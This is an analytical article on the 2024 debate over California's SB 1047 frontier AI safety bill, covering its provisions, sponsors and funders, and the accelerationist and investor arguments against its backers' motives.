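# Accelerationist attacks on AI safety advocates in the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047

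## SB 1047, its sponsors and their opponents

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A rule for those companies would have been close to a rule for the industry, and the bill drew more attention outside the state than most state bills do. Members of Congress, Elon Musk and many of Silicon Valley's venture capitalists took sides. A good part of the argument was about who was behind the bill, who paid them and what they believed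 about human extinction.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* mistakenly presented these thresholds as alternatives, which made the bill sound broader than it was. Developers who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) had the same duties if the extra training was large enough and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could adjust the computing threshold, but the $100 million threshold could change only with inflation or through a new law.

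In their June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had taken about a tenth of that computing power. They therefore treated the bill as a rule for models that, as far as anyone knew, did not yet exist. Much of the dispute arose because nobody could point to a covered model and show what it could or could not do.

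The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". It defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, and any other harm of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

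Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The company had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and other sensitive information redacted. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, which mattered for open models because anyone can download and run their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

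The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to California's Attorney General.

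The Attorney General could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model at the $100 million floor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions and damages were also available. Developers had to take "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law. A few days after the veto, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the text in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described the bill as a kind of negligence statute that the state could enforce even without a specific harm. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason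 University, accepted that description but objected that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such models, or what it meant to "materially enable" a harm.

Other parts of the bill got less attention. It protected employees who reported dangers to the state, even if their employer had broken no law. It required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers. A consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the regulations on thresholds and audits. Earlier drafts had given a larger role to a separate Frontier Model Division, which Wiener dropped in the August 2024 amendments.

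### From bill of intent to veto

Wiener had first set out the idea in September 2023 in SB 294, a "bill of intent" that sketched a law without imposing any duties. According to The Markup, he told startup founders that his office began listening to people in the tech industry that autumn. The full bill followed in February. The version first heard in April was broader than the final one in at least one respect. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), it had no $100 million floor and covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations.

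The dates and votes below follow the legislature's action log, as copied in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
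| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16, according to the official record in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the votes by name. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* reported the vote as 41–9 on the day. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80-seat house, so the reporter probably saw the tally before the remaining members had voted.

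No senator voted against the bill in committee, and only one did on the floor in May. Nine voted no when it returned to the Senate in August, even though amendments had mostly softened it. Ball said the public argument over the bill picked up around May and grew through the summer. The timing suggests that this argument may have influenced the vote, but roll calls do not show which arguments, if any, changed senators' votes.

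Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). An override requires two-thirds of both houses and rarely happens (CalMatters, 2024), and the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that threshold. Vetoes are ordinary, and Newsom rejected nearly 16 percent of the roughly 1,200 bills that reached him that year.

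A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes its requirements to disclose risk assessments and report serious incidents. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also backed SB 53. The third, the CAIS Action Fund, is not among the sponsors listed as of July 2025 in *CalCompute* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

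### The author, the sponsors and their world

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author. A sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps develop and promote it, but has no vote. In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator, and people confuse the two usages. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called Wiener the bill's sponsor on the Lawfare podcast. Sponsorship is a public role. The Senate Judiciary Committee named all three of SB 1047's sponsors on the first page of its analysis for the April hearing, before most of the industry was paying attention.

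Among the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund) drew most of the attacks. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* described it as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research and advocacy charity that Dan Hendrycks directs. Like many American advocacy organisations, CAIS has a separate lobbying body because of tax law. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can receive a tax deduction, but the charity may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group may lobby freely, but its donors don't receive that deduction.

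Encode Justice, the second sponsor, is a youth organisation that campaigns against harms from AI, including present ones such as algorithmic bias. Economic Security California Action, also a sponsor, belongs to a network that campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. Neither group started out with a focus on human extinction, although critics speak of the sponsors as a single bloc. The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

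Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its early followers gave mainly to global health. Many later came to think that preventing catastrophes, including ones from AI, could do more good, and the movement became a large source of money and staff for AI safety work. Its reputation suffered in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in fraud. The biggest grantmaker close to the movement is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune that Open Philanthropy funded CAIS and that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded other groups that supported the bill. Garry Tan, who runs the startup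 incubator Y Combinator, answered a list of these supporters with "EA just doing EA things."

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, and it covers a wide range of views. People in the field often state their p(doom), or personal probability of catastrophe. Rozenshtein put his at perhaps 5 percent, which he said was still a big problem, but he also feared that the bill would in effect ban advanced open models. A person could therefore take the risk of extinction seriously and still have grave doubts about SB 1047, a position the label does not account for.

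### Who opposed it

The bill's opponents were a loose collection of people with different reasons, and not all of them attacked its backers personally. Online, though, people tended to treat the fight as having only two sides. Wiener compared it to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs of *West Side Story*, and Frazier said the bill had become a litmus test for membership of the AI safety community.

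Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible because they expect its benefits to far outweigh its harms. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is an online movement that took shape on Twitter in 2022, and its name is a jab at effective altruism. Its followers see technological growth as the main source of human progress and regard most attempts to slow it as dangerous. They objected to SB 1047 on principle, so amendments were unlikely to satisfy them. Ball mentions a related group, the "techno-libertarians", who opposed the bill from the first day.

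Venture investors shared some of this outlook but also had money in the companies they spoke for. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned most visibly. It warned in an open letter that the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage investment. Y Combinator circulated another letter, which more than 130 startup founders signed. Wiener publicly replied to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by the two firms.

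Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill in the end, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic had earlier refused to support the bill unless Wiener changed it, and Microsoft told KQED that it had no position. Trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet did much of the detailed work against the bill. The Chamber pointed out that one exemption required developers to certify a model as safe before training it, when they could not yet test it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the provision confusing and removed the exemption. This did not give the Chamber the relief it wanted, because it left all covered models subject to the bill's duties.

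Academics and open-source developers worried chiefly about models that anyone may download and modify. They argued that if developers could be liable for what others did with these models, companies would stop releasing them, and university labs and startups would lose tools they depend on. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng both opposed the bill. Ng wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was less critical. He told Goldman that he agreed with the aim of making developers accountable, but that the text overlooked the public bodies and research coalitions that also build large models. Some of the scholars who criticized the bill also worked in industry. Ng runs an investment fund, and Yann LeCun, another prominent critic, was Meta's chief AI scientist.

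Some policy writers who were not part of e/acc also opposed the bill, most notably Ball. He called the risks of AI serious, and he favoured making companies publish their safety plans and protecting whistleblowers, both of which the bill would have done. He objected that the bill's central standard was vague, that it could hardly coexist with open versions of much more capable models, and that California was in effect legislating for the whole country. Three Democratic members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area, Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also opposed it. Pelosi criticised the bill but not the motives behind it, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

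Ball also said later that many of the criticisms of Wiener and his coalition had been unfair or at least overstated, except the criticism that they had been unwilling to change the core of the bill until very late. Other critics went much further. They attacked the bill's backers for taking money from donors close to effective altruism, for having CAIS help draft the bill and set up a lobbying arm, and, in Hendrycks's case, for holding a stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. They also revisited what the backers had said about extinction and open models. Such arguments from motive cannot by themselves show that a bill is bad, but people who ask a state to pass a law can expect questions about their money and interests. The questions for each charge are whether the backers did what their critics said and whether it had any bearing on the bill.

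## The accelerationist and investor case against the bill's backers

Critics were already accusing people who warn about AI of doing so for money, or out of something like religious zeal, before SB 1047 existed. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, made this accusation in June 2023, three months before Wiener published his first outline. Much of what critics said about CAIS and its donors in the summer of 2024 closely resembles it.

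### Andreessen's two essays

On 6 June 2023, a16z published Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Most of the essay is about AI rather than its critics. Andreessen argues that software has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, that an unfalsifiable prediction of extinction is unscientific, and that the law already forbids the crimes people might commit with AI.

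His attack on motives uses "Baptists and Bootleggers", an idea economists took from Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, as SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised it, the Baptists of AI spread a moral panic and the Bootleggers make money from the resulting regulation. His example is the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks, but he says the banks used the law for their own purposes and grew larger.

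In that example, the bootleggers are companies that a law protects from competition. Andreessen then stretches the word to cover anyone who receives a salary or grant to warn about AI. He writes of people who call themselves AI safety experts, AI ethicists or AI risk researchers: "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

This argument differs from the one about banks because a bank profits from a banking law only if it passes, while a researcher draws the same salary whether or not a bill passes and may even find it easier to raise money while the danger looks unaddressed. People whose jobs depend on a problem do tend to think it is serious, which is a reason for some caution. But that applies to many experts, and people whose income depends on a technology have the opposite bias.

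Andreessen also calls AI risk a "cult" whose wealthy donors included, "until recently", Sam Bankman-Fried. He uses "doomer" more broadly than most of the bill's critics later did, applying it to people worried about lost jobs or harmful speech as well as those worried about extinction. His definition might have covered Encode Justice for its work on algorithmic bias alone.

Andreessen himself warns against this kind of argument in the essay. He writes that it "isn't sufficient" to identify the actors and impugn their motives, and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He later questions their motives anyway. He says he would not normally do so, but that the believers' position is unscientific and some of them already call for violence, by which he means things like airstrikes on data centres. That justification does not easily apply to a bill about safety tests, audits and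 shutdown procedures.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October 2023 and covered much more than AI. Its best-known passage, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and lists "existential risk" first among the campaign's names. According to 404 Media, Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas. His list of enemies also includes an expert worldview that he calls "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable", as quoted by Fortune (2023). In 2024, three of the bill's critics also used the word "unelected" to describe the officials who would enforce it.

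In the manifesto, Andreessen also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he called the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Anyone who accepts this will think that the backers of a bill that slows AI are doing great harm, even if they mean well. According to Axios, his argument would have been powerful if he had stopped at the lives AI could save and left out the list of enemies.

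### The charge in 2024

Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, directed the charge at Dan Hendrycks in a post on X on 26 May 2024, five days after the Senate passed the bill. He wrote that he had listened to Hendrycks for several hours and found him "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous". He put Hendrycks's p(doom) at 80 percent and said this belief exposed the bill's "true intentions", which he described as confining advanced AI to a few supervised companies, destroying open-source AI, and holding developers liable forever. He also argued from the bill's text, quoting its language on shutdowns and on fine-tuning by third parties.

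Jeffries's reasoning about Hendrycks is hard to test, though, because both extreme and moderate statements would count as support for his charge. He reports that Hendrycks spoke moderately throughout and thought a sudden leap in AI capabilities unlikely, but he takes the moderation as a sign that Hendrycks is good at hiding what he wants.

Brian Chau made the most sustained case. He ran Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group opposed to restrictions on AI, and wrote a newsletter, From the New World. In "Block SB1047", published there in June, he called CAIS an "extremist organization" that thinks AI research is likely to lead to human extinction, and he concluded from this that the bill is designed to harm AI research itself. He also described CAIS as "SBF-funded", referring to Bankman-Fried, and warned of rule by "unelected decels", meaning people who want to decelerate AI. He made more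 ordinary objections too, for example that falling computing costs would bring more companies under the bill each year.

In August, Chau wrote for a wider audience in Reason. *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* named Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn as funders of a movement with "hundreds of millions of dollars" behind it. Chau argued that academics and companies had little reason to lobby on AI before SB 1047, so the safety movement had filled a "political vacuum" and lawmakers had heard only one side. He illustrated that side with CAIS's statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Someone can agree with that statement and still think extinction very unlikely, so it does not support his June claim about CAIS's beliefs.

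Wiener had disputed the idea of a vacuum before Chau's article appeared. In his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said that Y Combinator was among the first groups he had approached for comments in 2023. If so, at least one of the bill's main opponents had an early chance to comment.

Chau's language hardened after the mid-August amendments. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he admitted the bill had "genuinely improved", above all on criminal liability, but said it "serves only AI Doom's billionaire donors". He argued that Wiener could have made the changes in April and had held them back to win good publicity in August. Other people can check such a delay, unlike a hidden belief, but a legislator may also make concessions late because the pressure came late.

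In a later post at From the New World, Chau defined AI safety as a fusion of effective altruism with existing political interests that wanted to control AI. He thought the movement had shifted to talking about bioterrorism and national security without changing its aims. As evidence, he cited a complaint from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI risk groups, that many people at other organisations share its views but soften them in public.

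Garry Tan's remark "EA just doing EA things", which Goldman reported in mid-July, left readers to infer that support from effective altruists counts against a bill. Tan later explained his opposition without relying on that idea. Writing on Garry's List about a competition bill that he and Wiener were promoting together, he said that SB 1047 would have chilled AI development and threatened startups with overzealous regulation. He evidently did not think Wiener's motives ruled out working with him.

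On 11 August, Wiener (2024) complained to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that some opponents "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'".

Andreessen's partners at a16z focused more on the bill's text. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece of 19 June, Midha (2024) objected to the computing threshold, to liability for other people's misuse and to the burden on small developers. He called the safety concerns largely "science fiction" and the bill "blatant regulatory capture", but he thought the beneficiaries would be large technology companies and did not mention the sponsors' donors. This older bootlegger argument did not fit SB 1047 well, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill.

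Martin Casado, another a16z partner, made a similar case after the veto. On 10 December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he had called SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills before American lawmakers because of its liability for developers. He conceded that such liability was "maybe" worth having for AI, but said it broke with 30 to 40 years of software policy. Four days later, Casado (2024) published a commentary in *a16z partner Martin Casado* headlined "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". The headline presents his opponents' fears as a state of mind, with no mention of who pays those opponents.

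The more personal charge continued after the bill failed. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accused some safety advocates of serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes.

### Dean Ball's version

Dean Ball, whose objections to the bill's text were among the most careful anyone made, also wrote the best-developed version of the case against its backers. His essay *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* appeared in Pirate Wires, a site about technology and politics, in the second half of August, while the bill awaited its Assembly vote. Ball tried to explain why an ambitious San Francisco politician would alienate the technology industry for the sake of a small group of advocates.

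According to Ball, politicians felt they had to do something about AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and nearly all the groups then working on AI policy came out of effective altruism. Legislators listened to these groups because they were "the only ones who showed up". In Washington, he says, other voices soon joined in. The Senate held forums with more than 150 participants, from Max Tegmark, who fears catastrophe, to Andrew Ng, who does not, and the senators ended up warier of heavy regulation. Ball says Sacramento had no such process, and Wiener turned to Hendrycks and CAIS.

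Ball writes that CAIS had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He also traces an older link between Wiener and Open Philanthropy through housing. Wiener has long championed the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which wants cities to allow more homes, and Open Philanthropy was one of its early funders. It had given the group California YIMBY $500,000 by the time the group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. This shows that Wiener and people close to effective altruism had worked on the same side before, but it is thin evidence about AI because the money went to a housing group for a cause Wiener already supported.

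Most of Ball's criticism of the safety community would hold even if everyone in it were honest. He describes people who have worried about AI for decades, mostly among themselves, and have built institutions and a vocabulary around ideas that outsiders rarely get to test. Their proposals, he says, tend to reduce to "put us in charge of AI development and AI chips". He borrows the phrase "structurally power-seeking" from an OpenAI employee who had posted on the forum LessWrong, and it could fit a group even if every member sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster.

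Ball adds that people who help write a law are well placed for jobs enforcing it, and that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services under the bill. Ball says only that the company "may" do so, and notes that Hendrycks had announced he would divest.

Half of the essay's explanation concerns California's legislators rather than effective altruism. Ball thinks they see themselves as the country's only grown-ups on technology, and that Wiener wanted to set rules for everyone because Congress would not. In this account, CAIS told Wiener what he already wanted to hear. Ball's Wiener is an ambitious politician with his own views, which is hard to reconcile with Chau's portrayal of the bill as serving only its donors.

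### The argument step by step

Put together, these statements make an argument of five steps:

1. The bill's backers are a small group with an extreme belief, that AI will probably kill everyone.
2. A few billionaires pay for the group's work.
3. The group wrote the bill.
4. Its members stand to gain money or power from the bill.
5. The bill therefore serves them and not the public.

Few critics made every claim, and most of those who attacked the backers objected to the text as well.

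| Statement in 2024 | Extreme belief | Billionaires' money | Backers wrote it | Money or power to gain | Objections to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffries, 26 May | Yes | No | Implied | No | Yes |
| Chau, June to August | Yes | Yes | Implied | Implied | Yes |
| Midha, 19 June | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ball, August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claim about the backers' belief in extinction matters only if the people who shaped the bill hold that belief and it affected the text. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that Wiener and the leaders of Encode Justice and Economic Security California said they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction. The claim fits CAIS better. But the bill's definition of critical harm included harms far short of extinction, such as a $500 million cyberattack,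 which someone who sees no chance of extinction could still want to prevent. A critic would need to point to a provision that makes sense only if AI is likely to kill everyone. Jeffries pointed to the shutdown requirement, which is a fair candidate, although people also want to be able to switch off less dangerous machines.

Ball wrote that nearly everyone affected by the bill outside effective altruism opposed it, while Lovely cited statewide polls in its favour. Both can be right, because the people who build and invest in AI are a small part of California's population. The size of the group backing the bill is also weak evidence of whether that group was right.

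A list of grants alone cannot show that an organisation is its donors' mouthpiece, because the grants would look the same whether donors paid it to adopt a view or chose it because it already held that view. Donors who choose among existing groups still have influence, since they decide which views get money for an office and staff, and that milder claim is much easier to believe. Chau's hundreds of millions refers to a whole movement over many years and Ball's $10 million to one charity's general funding, so neither figure measures spending on SB 1047.

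It was not in itself irregular for CAIS, as a sponsor, to help draft the bill. Its role would be damning only if it also kept control of the text. Critics would have to show that provisions survived months of hearings and amendments, when other people could change them, because CAIS wanted them. Chau's complaint that Wiener made large changes only in August gives some support to the idea that the backers kept the core of the bill intact for a long time.

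To show that private gain motivated the bill's backers, critics would need to identify a benefit that depended on the bill and was large enough to sway someone. Ball named no person or post in his point about enforcement jobs, and because the bill never took effect, nobody can see who would have filled them. Hendrycks's company was a more specific case.

The claims about Hendrycks's beliefs and his financial motives also weaken each other. Someone who really thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of killing everyone already has enough reason to support a safety bill, so a share in a compliance business adds little to the explanation. People can have mixed motives, but evidence that Hendrycks is a fanatic makes it less likely that he is a profiteer. Andreessen partly avoided this problem by assigning the two roles to different people, but he then blurred the distinction by saying that some Baptists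 were Bootleggers too.

Even if the first four steps were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a bill can benefit both the people who wrote it and the public. A fire code, for example, benefits both sprinkler makers and the people in the building. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to show from the bill's contents that it does more harm than good.

### When a motive is evidence

A speaker's motives matter most when listeners cannot check a claim themselves. The debate over SB 1047 involved several such claims. Legislators had no covered model to examine, so they had to rely on experts to tell them whether one could help somebody make a biological weapon. It was reasonable to ask who paid those experts, what they had believed before they looked at the evidence, and whether anyone had consulted people who disagreed. Ball makes a fair argument of this kind in his account of the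 advice that reached Sacramento.

The same is true where a law leaves decisions to people it does not name. Nobody could tell from the bill's text how the Frontier Model Division in earlier drafts would use its power over thresholds and guidance, so it was sensible to ask about the outlook of its likely staff. A concealed interest deserves even more weight, because nobody has had the chance to take it into account.

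By contrast, whether developers had to be able to shut down copies outside their control depended on the bill's wording, not on Hendrycks's p(doom) or a16z's portfolio.

Even if CAIS's motive made its claims about the danger of AI worthless, a legislator would only be left not knowing how dangerous AI is. That would not show that AI is safe or that the bill would harm research. With the word "Consequently," Chau treats a reason to distrust CAIS as a finding about the bill.

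The discount applies to both sides. Lovely pointed out that a16z had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, that Andreessen sat on Facebook's board, and that the firm had backed Fei-Fei Li's startup, which her Fortune article against the bill did not mention. If a salary from a safety charity is a reason to process someone's statements "appropriately", so is a stake in the companies the bill would have regulated. Investors could reply that their interests are well known, whereas Andreessen was complaining about people who "present themselves as selfless champions of the public good". That reply is good where an interest was hidden, but weaker for CAIS's role as a whole, because its lobbying arm sponsored the bill openly.

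### What a16z told Wiener

On 2 August the firm formally answered Wiener's July letter in 14 pages signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter from a16z (2024) never mentions CAIS, Hendrycks, effective altruism, the sponsors' donors or anyone's belief in extinction, and it doesn't use the word "doomer". Ramaswamy writes that the firm is "confident" that Wiener means to protect Californians, and calls that a laudable goal. He disputes motives only when defending a16z's own, rejecting what he takes to be Wiener's description of the firm as fearmongers. He also openly states the firm's interest, citing more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

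Ramaswamy's other objections concerned the bill itself. He argued that startups would soon cross the $100 million threshold, that executives would have to swear under penalty of perjury to guesses about future risks, and that the bill created new civil liability. He said it would drive companies out of California, that its key terms were vague, that attackers could exploit the shutdown mechanism, and that it favoured closed models over open ones. He also raised two constitutional objections, that the bill burdened commerce between states and that it reached conduct outside California. Some of these points depend on contested readings of the text, but legislators could act on all of them, whereas they could not amend the bill to address complaints about Hendrycks's beliefs. The amendments later that month softened the criminal liability, as Chau acknowledged.

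The letter was typical of the firm's campaign materials. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* described a website a16z set up with a form letter for voters to send, and its theme was that the bill would let China take the lead. In July, Wiener answered the parts of Y Combinator's letter about perjury, vagueness and open source.

There is little evidence that the opponents deliberately divided the work, with some being polite to legislators and others savage in public. A chief legal officer writing to a senator has obvious reasons not to insult him, and may be thinking of a future lawsuit. The officer's silence about donors does not show that the firm thought them irrelevant, since Andreessen had published his views on a16z's website. Nor does it show that the firm was behind what others posted. Chau, Jeffries, Tan and Ball all worked elsewhere,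 and proving a joint strategy would require evidence such as payments, messages or shared drafts.

Jeffries is a better comparison because he spoke in both settings. In May he wrote on X about Hendrycks's hidden intentions. When Goldman interviewed him for Fortune in July, the remarks she printed were about an unelected board, the perjury clause and standards that could "change overnight". He may have adjusted to his audience, or she may have chosen the quotations about the bill.

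Midha advised opponents to call their Assembly members and then speak out on X, because legislators paid attention to what people said there.

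## The backers' answer

Wiener answered Y Combinator and a16z in an open letter on 1 July 2024, and a few days later he told Fortune that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Over the rest of the summer, he and his allies argued that support for the bill reached far beyond a small sect, and that its opponents were misdescribing the text and had money at stake.

### Who supported the bill

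Hinton and Bengio had both endorsed the bill by the time Wiener wrote, and neither was a marginal figure. Their support is weaker evidence against the charge of extreme beliefs, since both had signed CAIS's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. But staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it too, and this makes signing it poor evidence of extremism.

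According to Wikipedia's article on the bill, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom on 9 September to support it. Their letter is probably the backers' best evidence. Many signatories were contradicting a current or former employer, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Self-interest does not easily explain that. But the signatories were a small fraction of those companies' staff, and some may have come from the same circles as CAIS.

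Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and collected accounts from anonymous people on its side for his blog, Astral Codex Ten, thought Musk's endorsement helped by undercutting the idea that the bill came from Democrats hostile to progress. But Musk had already signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI on safety. Alexander gave Hendrycks much of the credit for the endorsement.

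The sponsors had different aims. Teenagers started Encode Justice, which describes itself as a movement of a thousand young people. Economic Security California Action's network came up with CalCompute, and Alexander says somebody struck a deal to combine its wish list with that of the safety advocates. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power", an argument that could also support a privacy bill.

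The coalition was narrower at first. Of the 39 organisations registered in support for the June hearing, roughly a dozen worked on AI safety, including student groups at Harvard and MIT, and many others were small startups or investors. The list also included the California council of the service workers' union SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered support if Wiener amended the bill. Critics had some reason to see a campaign by AI safety people in June, but less reason by September, when the *Los Angeles Times* and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had joined.

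Ball was unimpressed by the actors. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members near the end. He said they knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some dismissed it but backed the bill because they disliked AI in general. Alexander partly agreed. He thought the union's letter to Newsom read as if the union would support almost any bill against AI, although a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk.

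If Ball is right, the actors' support is very weak evidence of whether SB 1047 was a well-designed law. Their support also undermines the sect theory, because they backed the bill without sharing the belief in doom that supposedly lay behind it. A critic can reasonably call such a coalition opportunistic, but can't also claim that only believers in doom wanted the bill.

### What the polls asked

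The backers' favourite figure, 77 percent support, comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The firm described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems and add safeguards if the tests revealed a danger of catastrophe. The description did not name SB 1047 or include any argument against it, and the firm's memo does not identify a client. Economic Security Project Action, which sponsored the bill, nevertheless presented the 77 percent as voters "favoring the bill" in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The 80 percent in that headline came from a poll the group had commissioned of registered voters nationwide, most of whom lived outside California.

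The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran a fairer poll in July. Its question included the opponents' worry that such laws would hit small and open-source developers hardest (AIPI 2024). Support fell to 59 percent, with 20 percent opposed. Among tech workers, 64 percent supported the bill and 17 percent opposed it, according to AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. A later AIPI survey, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, found 65 percent in favour of the bill as it then stood and 25 percent against.

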